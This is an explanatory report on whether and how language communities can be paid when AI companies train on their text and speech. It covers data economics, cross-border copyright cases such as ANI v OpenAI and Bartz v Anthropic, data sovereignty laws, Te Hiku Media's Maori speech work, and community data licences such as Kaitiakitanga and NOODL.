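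Economists have a general reason to worry about charging for existing data, because data is nonrival. One person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so a thousand companies can train on the same recording. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the benefits, a firm's output is D^η × L, where D is its data, L is its labour and η measures the importance of data. Each sale also generates new data.

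Suppose ten identical firms each give equal weight to their own data and to the pooled data of all ten. A firm using only its own data has 0.5 units of data for each unit of output. If all ten share, each has 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 units, eleven times as much. With η at 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, output rises by a factor of 11^(0.05/0.95), or about 13 per cent, with no extra workers.

A price can prevent some of this sharing. Suppose an archive of Swahili speech cost $100,000 to record, and its owner charges $10,000 for a copy. A start-up that would gain only $6,000 from the archive won't buy it. That $6,000 benefit is lost, even though another copy would have cost almost nothing to make. If copies were free, the start-up would get one, but the owner would have no commercial reason to spend another $100,000 on the next archive. One solution is for a government or foundation to pay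 for the recording and let everyone use it for free.

Nonrivalry does not rule out all payment, though. Jones and Tonetti find that people who own their data want to sell it to many firms, and that this comes close to the best possible outcome in a wide range of their simulations. Firms that hoard data and governments that forbid its sale cause more waste. *Consumers should own their data*, their summary for general readers, adds that even these owners sell somewhat less than would be ideal. Their model treats data as a by-product of consumption, like the records a car collects while being driven, so it offers little guidance on how to fund an archive that someone must deliberately record. It does suggest that a country would do less damage by selling licences to every company than by giving one company exclusive access.

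*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) gives a more ambitious estimate of what restrictions cost. The Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels, published the paper, and Meta, which trains its own language models, funded the research. Biga estimates that unrestricted text and data mining could add €1.2 trillion to the European Union's GDP by 2035. The present EU rule, which permits commercial mining unless rightsholders opt out, would preserve €942 billion of that compared with a rule requiring prior permission. Biga recommends keeping the opt-out and treats the remaining €258 billion as the price of respecting creators' rights.

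These figures depend on how much a permission requirement would slow AI development, and Meta has an obvious interest in the answer. Biga's argument about permission is plausible without the figures. It holds that if developers need agreement from the owner of every text, too many people have a veto and nobody can build anything. A local company training a Swahili model would face this problem too, possibly with less money for lawyers than Google. But the argument doesn't apply to a levy, which lets companies train without permission and charges them afterwards. Biga objects to such fees because they could kill a young industry before it has any revenue to share. This is a reasonable concern for European start-ups, but a weaker reason for Kenya to exempt large American companies.

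### Why overlapping data sells cheaply

Suppose a company wants recordings from two speakers of the same language. Either set is worth 10, but the two together are worth only 11 because they mostly contain the same words and sounds. The company can tell each speaker that it expects to have the other's recordings, so hers add only 1. If she asks for more than 1, the company does better without her. Both settle for 1, and the company pays 2 for something worth 11. With a million speakers, each one's recordings would add almost nothing, even if the whole collection were very valuable.

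*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem with personal information. In its simplest example, a platform wants data from two users who are almost identical. The platform values information about each user at 1, and the first user values her privacy at only 1/2, so she sells. The platform now knows nearly everything about the second user, who has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for almost nothing. Her sale exposes the first user in turn, so the first user's price also falls to nearly zero.

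In that example, sellers accept less because others have already revealed their information, while in the language example, the buyer offers less because it can get similar material elsewhere. Overlap lowers the price in both cases, but a low price isn't always wasteful. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if the second user values her privacy at no more than 1, the sale is efficient and the platform keeps more of the gain. If she values it much more, the sale does more harm than good. Suppose each of the two speakers' sets of recordings cost 3 to make. The second set added only 1 in value, so it was not worth making, and the low price correctly discourages a third. Paying too little for recordings that already exist is mainly a question of fairness.

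If the two speakers bargain collectively, the company can no longer play one off against the other, and without an agreement it gets nothing. The most it would pay rises from 2 to 11. If the company and the speakers split the gain equally, the speakers receive 5.5, or 2.75 each. That is nearly triple what each would receive by negotiating separately, for the same data.

The group would be hard to hold together, because a speaker who leaves and sells alone can still give the company 10 of the 11. An association of Swahili speakers would therefore need almost everyone to join. It would also have to compete with broadcasters, Bible publishers and everything that crawlers have already copied. It would have the most bargaining power over new material that only it has, such as recordings of a rare dialect, and none where the law let companies take the data anyway. An association that did control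 the supply might set a price too high for local start-ups, which would bring back the waste that worries economists.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose different remedies. In their model, competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve the problem and may make it worse. They consider taxes on data transactions, and an intermediary that would alter each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. The intermediary could work for privacy, but it makes little sense for a language, because the company wants to buy what one person's Swahili has in common with other people's.

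### Whether cheap AI services are payment enough

AI companies can reply that speakers already get something in return, because they can use the finished model free or at a low price. Economists count such services as payment. Acemoglu and colleagues include them in the price of data, and Jones and Tonetti observe that people get Gmail partly in exchange for their data. The service can also be worth more to speakers than cash. If a $1 billion fund were divided by language share, Swahili would get roughly $48,000, or about a tenth of a cent for each of its 50 million speakers. One useful answer about a crop disease is probably worth more than that to a farmer.

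A Gmail user gets an email account in exchange for data, but someone whose blog is in a training corpus gets the same chatbot, at the same price, as someone who contributed nothing. The company can also raise that price at any time. The benefit depends on having a phone, a connection and a language the model handles well, so a Fijian speaker may get much less from the service than an English speaker. Free translations also don't make up for a translator's loss of her clients.

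## What copyright law gives authors in other countries

A Tanzanian novelist owns copyright in her book in the United States and India as well as at home, without having to register it anywhere. Of all the claimants, authors like her have the clearest rights under existing law. Whether she can collect compensation depends mostly on where the AI company copied the book and what that country's law allows.

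### National treatment and territoriality

The right of reproduction lets a copyright owner decide who may copy a work. A developer usually copies a text several times before training begins, for example when a crawler downloads it and when software saves a cleaned version. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished model is also a copy.

More than 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention of 1886, the main copyright treaty. It requires each member to give authors from other member countries the same protection as its own authors, a duty called national treatment. If the Tanzanian novelist sues in California, she has the same rights as an American novelist. She also faces the same exceptions, so if American law lets companies train on American novels for free, it lets them train on hers for free too.

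Tanzania can't change this by passing a stricter law, because copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs only what people do in that country. Suppose a company filters Swahili text in Ireland, trains a model in Iowa and sells the chatbot in Kenya. Irish law covers copying during filtering, American law covers copying during training, and Kenyan law covers any copies the chatbot produces for Kenyan users. A company that can choose where to train has a reason to choose a country with lenient copyright law.

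National treatment also makes it harder for a government to use copyright to bring money into the country. If Kenya gave authors a new right to payment for AI training in Kenya, it would generally have to extend the right to American and British authors too. Since English dominates the web, those foreign authors might collect most of the money.

### Exceptions that allow training

The Berne Convention lets countries make exceptions to the right of reproduction under a three-step test. An exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Countries have interpreted the test very differently.

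American fair use is open-ended. A court considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the work. Fair dealing, which India, Canada and Britain use, covers only a list of permitted purposes, such as research or criticism. The defendant has to show that the use served one of these purposes and was fair. Some countries also have exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large collections.

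| Place | Main rule | Commercial training without permission |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use | Sometimes, depending on the facts |
| India | Fair dealing | Provisionally yes, for freely available articles |
| European Union | Text and data mining exception | Yes, with lawful access, unless the rightsholder has opted out |
| Japan | Exception for uses such as data analysis | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner |
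| Britain | Text and data mining exception | No, because it covers only non-commercial research |

The European opt-out helps authors who know about it. A Swahili blogger who has never heard of the EU's copyright directive probably hasn't added a machine-readable opt-out notice to her website, so a company can copy her posts in Europe without asking.

### The Delhi ruling on fair dealing

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. It claimed that OpenAI had copied its articles for training and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. It asked for an interim injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from using its work until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on 24 July 2026. His findings are provisional and don't decide the case.

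ANI won the first part of the argument because, in India, storing a text electronically counts as reproducing it, even if the company later deletes the file. OpenAI therefore needed an exception, and it relied on one that allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research".

The law firm AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains why the judge treated OpenAI's training as private use for research, even though its chatbot has millions of users. India's parliament had excluded commercial use from some copyright exceptions but not from this one, so OpenAI's profits didn't disqualify it. The judge considered the use "private" because a company could make private use of a work, and only OpenAI's own models had access to the stored articles. Training also counted as research, because the judge saw no reason to limit the word to research by humans.

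Geist's *From CCH to ChatGPT* traces some of this reasoning to a 2004 decision in which Canada's Supreme Court treated fair dealing as a right of users and held that lawyers doing research for profit could rely on it. The Indian judge drew on the Berne Convention's three-step test to decide whether OpenAI's use was fair. He asked whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether this had harmed ANI's business and whether ChatGPT served the public interest.

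ANI produced no evidence that it had lost subscribers or revenue. The judge also thought ChatGPT was no substitute for a news agency because ChatGPT does many other things, such as translation. This second reason seems weak, since phones also do many things and still replaced most people's cameras. But the lack of evidence was a good reason to refuse an order before trial.

ANI also failed to show that any model had been trained on its articles. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, ANI's examples were published after the models' training cut-off dates. The judge considered fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily during training. A smaller publisher can't count on such an admission from a company that keeps its training data secret.

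The claim about ChatGPT's answers failed for a related reason. ChatGPT had probably looked up the articles when ANI's staff asked about them, so the answers couldn't show that a model had memorised anything. The judge left that question for trial. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so he compared only how ANI and ChatGPT had expressed them, and found the wording wasn't close enough to infringe.

ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, and the judge counted this against ANI. He reasoned that if ANI could put a price on its articles, money could make up for any loss it later proved. ANI also hadn't blocked OpenAI's crawlers, though it could have, and OpenAI had put ANI's website on its own blocklist.

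The judge also thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training needed licences from multiple sources. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts this with a government panel's proposal to make developers pay for a compulsory licence. In *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, the lawyers Bhalla and Singhal expect the ruling to reduce pressure on AI companies to buy licences from Indian publishers.

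The ruling leaves open what happens when a company uses pirated copies or gets around a paywall. A publisher could therefore strengthen its legal position by putting its articles behind a paywall. This may suit a financial newspaper, but a small Hausa news site that depends on being easy to find would lose many of its readers.

### Whether Indian law covers copying in America

OpenAI also argued that Indian law didn't apply to training on American servers. The court's power to hear the case was fairly easy to establish, since ANI has its registered office in Delhi and India's Copyright Act lets owners sue where they do business. But a court that can hear a case can still find that the defendant did nothing in that country that violates its copyright law.

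In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), two advisers appointed by the judge disagreed about whether Indian law applied to OpenAI's training. Professor Arul George Scaria agreed with OpenAI that accessing data from India wasn't enough for it to apply. Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer, replied that the training process included accessing the data in India and transmitting it abroad.

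The judge sided with Ramanujan. He described storage on the American servers as the last step in a chain that began in India, and said companies could otherwise evade Indian law by moving that step abroad. He also declined to separate the training from ChatGPT's answers, which people receive in India. But he held only that it "cannot be said at this stage" that ANI was trying to apply Indian law abroad.

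This finding is in tension with the one on fair dealing. The judge relied on an earlier case in which people in India shared pirated course materials over Telegram, a messaging service that stored them in Singapore. Indian users could get those copies. But the judge found OpenAI's use of ANI's articles private because nobody outside the company could get the copies, and he found that ChatGPT's answers didn't reproduce the articles. On those findings, it is hard to see how any infringing copy reached an Indian user.

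OpenAI challenged the finding in a filing on 21 November, arguing that merely accessing content doesn't infringe copyright and that all the acts behind the training claim took place outside India, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). ANI replied that training begins with taking articles from its website in India. ANI's argument has practical appeal, because rejecting it may leave Indian publishers unable to challenge foreign training in their own courts.

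Even if ANI wins this point, the reasoning may not help publishers elsewhere. An AI company may get a Kenyan newspaper's articles without doing anything in Kenya if the newspaper keeps its website on an American server or if the company gets the articles from Common Crawl.

ANI has appealed too. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that ANI argues India allows only fair dealing for specific purposes, and that the exception for private use and research doesn't permit commercial exploitation on this scale. Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content* (2026) reports that a two-judge bench declined in September to restrain OpenAI before hearing its side. The bench listed the appeal for 5 December 2026, and no result appears to be public as of that date.

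ANI has to win on both territory and fair dealing to get paid for training under Indian law. If it loses on territory, it could still sue in the United States, but the court would then judge whether the training was lawful under American law.

### Getty in London and GEMA in Munich

In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because the training had taken place abroad, so the court never decided whether it was lawful. Getty might have had a strong claim if the training had taken place in Britain, since the country's text and data mining exception doesn't cover commercial work.

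To get round the problem, Getty argued that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into Britain. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model's parameters didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs, though she later allowed Getty to appeal on that point. Getty has also sued Stability in California.

A week after the British ruling, a court in Munich reached a different conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in its parameters counted as reproduction, and that the text and data mining exception didn't cover this. It granted an injunction, although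 the ruling was not final.

The two courts disagreed about what counts as a copy, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word. ANI cited GEMA's victory in Delhi, but the Indian judge distinguished that case because ANI had used prompts designed to extract its articles and still hadn't obtained substantial copies.

The Munich approach could help foreign authors because they can use a chatbot at home to collect evidence of copying. If a model reproduces a Kenyan novelist's chapters for users in Nairobi, she can complain about those copies under Kenyan law wherever the company trained the model. But models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, so a famous song on thousands of websites is much easier to extract than a Fijian poem on one. Authors who are already successful would therefore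 often have the best evidence.

Canadian news organisations are also suing OpenAI in Ontario. Geist reports that their case survived a challenge to the court's jurisdiction, but Canadian courts have not yet decided whether training is fair dealing.

### American fair use

An author who can't sue at home may have to sue in the United States, where many leading AI companies are based. Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors lost because they hadn't proved that the model's output would dilute the market for their books, but Judge Vince Chhabria said that training without permission would often be illegal.

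In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The large cases against OpenAI are still undecided, so American law has no general answer on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

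A foreign author probably has the best chance when a product competes directly with the work it was trained on. For example, a Swahili dictionary app trained on the definitions in a Tanzanian publisher's dictionary looks more like ROSS than a general chatbot does. A novelist would find it harder to show that a chatbot reduced her sales.

Foreign authors usually can't claim statutory damages or legal fees in a US court unless they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before it was infringed. The same rule applies to American authors, who generally also have to register a work before they can sue at all. Foreign authors can sue without registering because the Berne Convention forbids making protection depend on such formalities.

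Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work in ordinary cases, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Without them, the author has to prove her actual loss or the profit the company made from her book. For one Tanzanian novel in a corpus of trillions of tokens, either amount might be less than the cost of flying to California for the lawsuit.

### Who Anthropic's book settlement paid

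Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and The Rio Times reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement is the best evidence so far of who gets paid when copyright owners win a large sum from an AI company. Judge Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use but allowed claims over downloading pirated books to continue. The settlement resolved those claims and didn't establish a price for training.

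Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Only about 480,000 books qualified for payment, at roughly $3,000 each before legal costs. Duplicates explain part of the difference, but the eligibility rules also excluded a great many works. Each book had to:

- be in one of the pirated collections Anthropic downloaded;
- have an ISBN or an Amazon identification number;
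- have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication;
- have been registered before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

These rules applied regardless of an author's nationality or language, but in practice they favoured books published in the United States, where publishers often register new titles as a matter of routine. A novelist published only in Dar es Salaam had little reason to register in Washington. Without registration, she would get nothing for her Swahili novel, even if Anthropic downloaded it from the same pirate library as an American bestseller.

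If a New York publisher had released an English translation of her novel and registered it in time, the translation could have qualified. The rights holders in that edition, including its publisher, might then share the roughly $3,000. The original Swahili text would be more useful for teaching a model Swahili, but it would still earn nothing.

Authors left out of the settlement kept their claims, so they could in principle sue separately. But they would have to sue before the legal deadline and without the prospect of statutory damages. The settlement also doesn't help most people whose writing is in Common Crawl, because blog posts and forum comments don't have ISBNs.

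### Material that copyright doesn't protect

Copyright usually doesn't protect a story until somebody writes it down or records it. Federal copyright law in the United States has this requirement. It seriously limits protection for literature in languages where most of it is oral.

Even once a story is recorded, the rights may belong to the visiting linguist and not to the elder who told it. A similar question came up in the ANI case, which involved interviews as well as articles. CMS reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that an interview belongs to the person who speaks, because the journalist contributes nothing original. The judge provisionally accepted that ANI owned its material, based on its contracts with staff. A community that wants to keep the rights in its elders' recordings would be wise to settle ownership in writing before recording starts.

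Suppose a company collects speech data by asking 500 Hausa speakers to read out sentences such as "The bus leaves at nine". The speakers didn't write the sentences, and nobody owns the way Hausa speakers pronounce their vowels, so the speakers would have to rely on a contract or on privacy law for any payment. Whoever organised the recordings may own the rights in them, so another company might need permission to copy the audio.

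Anyone can use a text for free once its copyright expires. The Berne Convention generally requires copyright to last for the author's lifetime plus 50 years, and many countries add another 20. *Al-Inkishafi*, a Swahili poem from the early nineteenth century, has long been out of copyright. A modern editor may own the copyright in her notes and translation, but an AI company can copy the original verses without paying anyone.

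Nobody owns a language's grammar or vocabulary, so a company can train its model on whatever text in the language is cheapest. If Swahili novelists demanded payment, the company could use old poems, openly licensed articles or recordings it made itself. The model might be worse, because Swahili has much less of this material than English does. The novelists could charge for that difference in quality, but copyright wouldn't let them charge for the use of Swahili itself.

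## Data sovereignty laws and community data licences

Copyright gives nobody the right to charge for the use of a language such as Swahili or Māori, so many governments and communities seeking authority over data appeal instead to data sovereignty, the claim of a state or people to govern data about them or produced by them. The term covers very different policies, such as building more data centres at home or giving elders a say over recordings of their voices, and its supporters are not necessarily asking for money.

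### Four meanings of data sovereignty

The most literal form of data sovereignty is data localisation, which means keeping certain data on servers inside the country. New Zealand's Office of the Māori Trustee is moving its data from offshore centres to one in New Zealand after years of negotiation with Microsoft, according to Metacast's *Fears that New Zealanders are losing control of their private information*. Localisation can make it harder for foreign authorities to access private records, but it does little to keep content out of training data, because a crawler can download a public web page as easily from a server in Auckland as from one in Virginia.

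Other laws let data leave the country only on certain conditions, for example if the receiving country protects it well enough. The European Union does this for personal data. Such rules suit a hospital sending patient records abroad, but they are poorly suited to the open web. In 2003, under an earlier version of the EU rules, the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer who put people's personal details on a web page had not transferred them abroad, even though anyone in the world could read the page.

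Data sovereignty can also mean state control of public datasets, such as official statistics and a national broadcaster's archives. This is the version most likely to earn a government money. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) reports that when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for data in local languages, they were told they would need a licence first because models trained on the data could make money. A state can charge this way only for material it holds and hasn't already put online. In this case, the demand fell on data scientists working on African languages, not on a foreign AI company.

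Indigenous data sovereignty gives a people authority over their data, and they may want to exercise that authority against their own government. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation owns information about its members collectively, controls how others collect and use it, can see it wherever it is held, and preferably keeps the files itself. Downes describes the result as a separate sphere of data management outside the jurisdiction of the crown, and thinks other cultures and societies might consider it too.

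The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Of the CARE and OCAP principles, collective benefit comes closest to compensation. But neither set legally binds a company unless a contract or statute has adopted it.

Defining data sovereignty by the state's authority can leave a people within that state without a say over its own data. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) quotes a definition of data sovereignty as managing information according to the laws and customs of the nation-state where it is located. By that definition, a company could hold Māori recordings in Wellington, obey New Zealand law, and respect data sovereignty without asking any Māori. Te Hiku, a Māori broadcaster, avoids this by applying the idea to the customs of its own tribes.

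### What data laws cover

The African Union's Data Policy Framework, which member governments endorsed in 2022, has the widest scope of the policies discussed here. It covers both personal and non-personal data, including material such as a Swahili web page about fishing, and it encourages African countries to let data flow between them under common standards. But the framework consists of recommendations to governments, so neither a Tanzanian author nor Tanzania itself can sue under it.

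Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 binds companies, including foreign ones that process the personal data of people in Kenya. It sets conditions for sending personal data abroad and lets the government require that some processing take place on servers in Kenya. Anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the Act can claim compensation.

If a woman in Mombasa blogs in Swahili about her divorce and about repairing bicycles, the Act covers the divorce posts because they contain information about identifiable people. It hardly applies to the bicycle posts, although they may be just as useful for teaching a model Swahili. Even for the divorce posts, the Act lets companies collect personal data indirectly when the person has deliberately made it public. She could argue that the Act generally requires express consent for commercial use. If she won, her compensation would cover the damage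 she suffered, not the value of her Swahili to the company.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. Penalties under the Act go to the government, but they are punishments for breaking the rules, not payment for using data. *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that India launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training in October 2026. The handbook is meant to get more data to developers safely.

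New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024). New Zealand law does recognise the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure, and the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Māori and the Crown upholds Māori authority over their taonga. This gives Māori a strong argument against their own government, but foreign AI companies are not parties to the treaty.

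None of these laws and policies creates a right to payment for text already published on the web. Folklore laws in some countries come closer for traditional songs and stories, but they don't cover ordinary writing or speech.

### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Some communities have responded to the lack of legal rights by keeping their data to themselves and setting their own terms for its use. The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand.

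Te Hiku began as a radio station in 1990. Its presenters interviewed elders in the local dialect, and its staff took tape recorders to community meetings. In 2013 the elders agreed that the station should put its archive online. Te Hiku built its own website and app, because large platforms require users to sign over certain rights to whatever they upload. The archive now includes about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

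Te Hiku wanted transcripts of the archive, but typing them by hand was slow, so it decided to build a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text. Such a program learns from recordings paired with accurate transcripts, and the quickest way to get these is to ask people to read written sentences aloud. Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read. It then opened the project to learners, children and everyone else in a campaign called Kōrero Māori.

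In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person. This was enough to train a speech recogniser.

Māori speakers had more reason to trust Te Hiku than to trust a foreign company. Te Hiku had broadcast in their language for decades, and it promised to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. A company without that trust would probably have had to pay a lot for the recordings.

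### How accurate the recogniser is

NVIDIA reports that the recogniser transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori and English with 82 per cent. NVIDIA supplied the chips and some of the software, so it has an interest in reporting success, but Te Hiku's own account is similar. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. This rate counts the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken.

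The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 over the same period, and Te Hiku switched to a better type of model, so the improvement can't all be due to the data. Some of the added data was in English. Neither figure shows how well another company's recogniser would have done on the same recordings.

The error rate also misses things that matter to speakers. In the far north, people often pronounce *whakarongo* ("to listen") as *hakarongo* but still write it with "wh". Te Hiku's earlier models handled this correctly, but a newer version with a lower error rate wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write an "h" whenever it heard one.

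Leoni and colleagues held the new version back, even though it was better by the usual measure. They fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings with a lot of regional variation, and more than 500 hours of artificial examples that switched between languages. A company that served a hundred languages might never have noticed the problem. This is a good argument for community control, whether or not anyone has a right to be paid.

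### The offers Te Hiku refused

Te Hiku has turned down several companies that asked to commercialise its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that it is up to Māori to decide whether Apple's assistant, Siri, should speak their language.

In 2018 Te Hiku also objected when Lionbridge, an American translation company, planned to pay Māori speakers to help develop speech recognition. In 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* (2018), Jones complained that such companies translate apps into Indigenous languages and "sell that back". Lionbridge replied that minority languages were often left out of technology. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, praised Te Hiku's work but pointed out that it had a conflict of interest. Te Hiku was building its own speech technology, so Māori speakers who wanted the paid work could reasonably question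 whether a competitor of Lionbridge should speak for them.

Te Hiku has accepted limits on its own ability to make money. In a release concerning Te Hiku, the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) listed conditions for access to archive recordings. Nobody could gain financially from the access or reuse the recordings beyond what the parties had agreed. A community that wanted compensation would be unlikely to accept the first condition, but it makes sense if the aim is to keep the recordings from becoming a product.

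A Māori speech recogniser cannot be built without Indigenous data, which gives Te Hiku its bargaining power. Jones has sometimes put the case more strongly. He told a business forum in 2025 that "there is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*), which is plainly untrue of most AI.

### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI didn't need to ask Te Hiku for anything when it scraped Māori audio from the web to train Whisper, which it released in September 2022. Te Hiku staff responded in a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, they ask where the Indigenous data came from, who gave the developers access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result as open source.

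Whisper's open release makes the problem worse for Te Hiku, though many people would count the free download in the model's favour. Once thousands of people have copies, OpenAI can't remove the Māori language from those copies, even if it wants to.

An exchange on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows how hard it is to remove a community's data from a trained model. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed consulting Māori about the use of their data and retraining Whisper without it. Someone replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because only it had the training data, and suggested a workaround. Whisper labels the language of each recording before transcribing it, so a user can set the probability of the Māori label to zero, and the model will never choose it.

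This hides what the model learned from the recordings but doesn't remove it, and anyone who wants Māori transcripts can use an unmodified copy. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku said in the discussion that he wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI got it, and that he wasn't asking for access to it. Without those answers, a speaker can't tell whether Whisper was trained on her voice.

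### The Kaitiakitanga licence

*Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship. Te Hiku says it looks after the recordings people entrust to it but doesn't own them, and it has written a set of licences based on this principle. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly describes information as a living taonga that people should steward rather than own. A guardian can still charge for access, as many museums do.

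The terms vary with the tool:

- Users of Te Hiku's programming interface, which lets other software use its speech tools, must not use it for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build Māori corpora.
- Users of its transcription service may not use it to build Māori datasets or language models, under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*. Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian.
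- Its pronunciation app processes recordings on the user's phone. If the user chooses to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes their guardian and may use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help the language.

The ban on building datasets is the most important term commercially. Without it, a company could download thousands of hours of Māori radio, run them through Te Hiku's service, and train a rival speech recogniser on the transcripts. The company would then get most of the value of Te Hiku's archive, even if Te Hiku never shared its recordings.

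The licence has no price list. Te Hiku considers each request according to *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols, so free access depends on its approval, not on where the applicant lives. Any benefit from the data is supposed to go back to its source and towards reviving the language. Kukutai reports that users of the programming interface must sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku could therefore sue a user who broke the terms or, presumably, cut off their access, which is much cheaper.

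Te Hiku describes the licence as a work in progress that will change "as we see fit". This flexibility suits a community still working out what it wants, but a cautious company might not want to build a product under terms that can change. Courts in New Zealand have some experience with tikanga, but a judge in California would need experts to explain whether a use complied with it.

Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the Kaitiakitanga licence the default for cultural content from a New Zealand government lab, with Te Hiku's permission. *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) proposes five more licences based on it. Taiuru thinks discussions of Māori data sovereignty have usually ignored how Māori traditionally owned property.

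### NOODL and Esethu

African researchers have had more reason to share their data, because they depend on one another's datasets. Okorie and Marivate describe a project led by Makerere University in Uganda, which released text and speech in East African languages under a Creative Commons licence. The licence lets anyone use the data, even commercially, if they credit the source and share any adapted dataset on the same terms. Some speakers donated their voices, and a company could now sell them a product based on the recordings. Some companies may also avoid the data because they don't want to publish their improved datasets.

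A non-commercial licence doesn't solve this either. The owner can still sell commercial permission separately, but Okorie and Marivate doubt that the owner could often collect payment, because data is hard to trace once a model has been trained on it.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) distinguishes users in Africa and developing countries from everyone else, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Users in the Global South get permissive terms, while users in high-income countries have to give some benefit back, according to Open Future's *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*. CIPIT's *NOODL* reports that researchers at Maseno University in Kenya used the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo, the language of the Luo people.

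For example, a start-up in Kisumu could use the Dholuo data in a farming app without owing the university anything, while a company in California would owe something in return. Copyright's national treatment rule generally stops Kenya from passing a law that charges only foreigners, but a private owner can offer different terms to different people.

Deciding who counts as a foreign user is difficult. The Californian company might open an office in Nairobi or buy a finished model from the start-up in Kisumu. A dataset provider would have to ensure that the obligation still applied after such deals, and then find out that they had happened. No regulator does this work, so if Maseno suspected a foreign company of breaking the terms, the university would normally have to pursue the company itself.

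Tarkowski (2026), in his report for Open Future, agrees with the licence's premise that open licensing has failed to deal with imbalances of power. He calls NOODL an experiment, which seems right. The licence offers a way to ask for a fair return, but one university's use of it is little evidence of whether a large AI company would pay.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how licence fees are spent, and proposes that the fees from a dataset pay for more data in the same language. Suppose speech in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages, costs $50 an hour to record and transcribe. A $10,000 licence would fund another 200 hours, which would make the dataset more attractive to the next customer.

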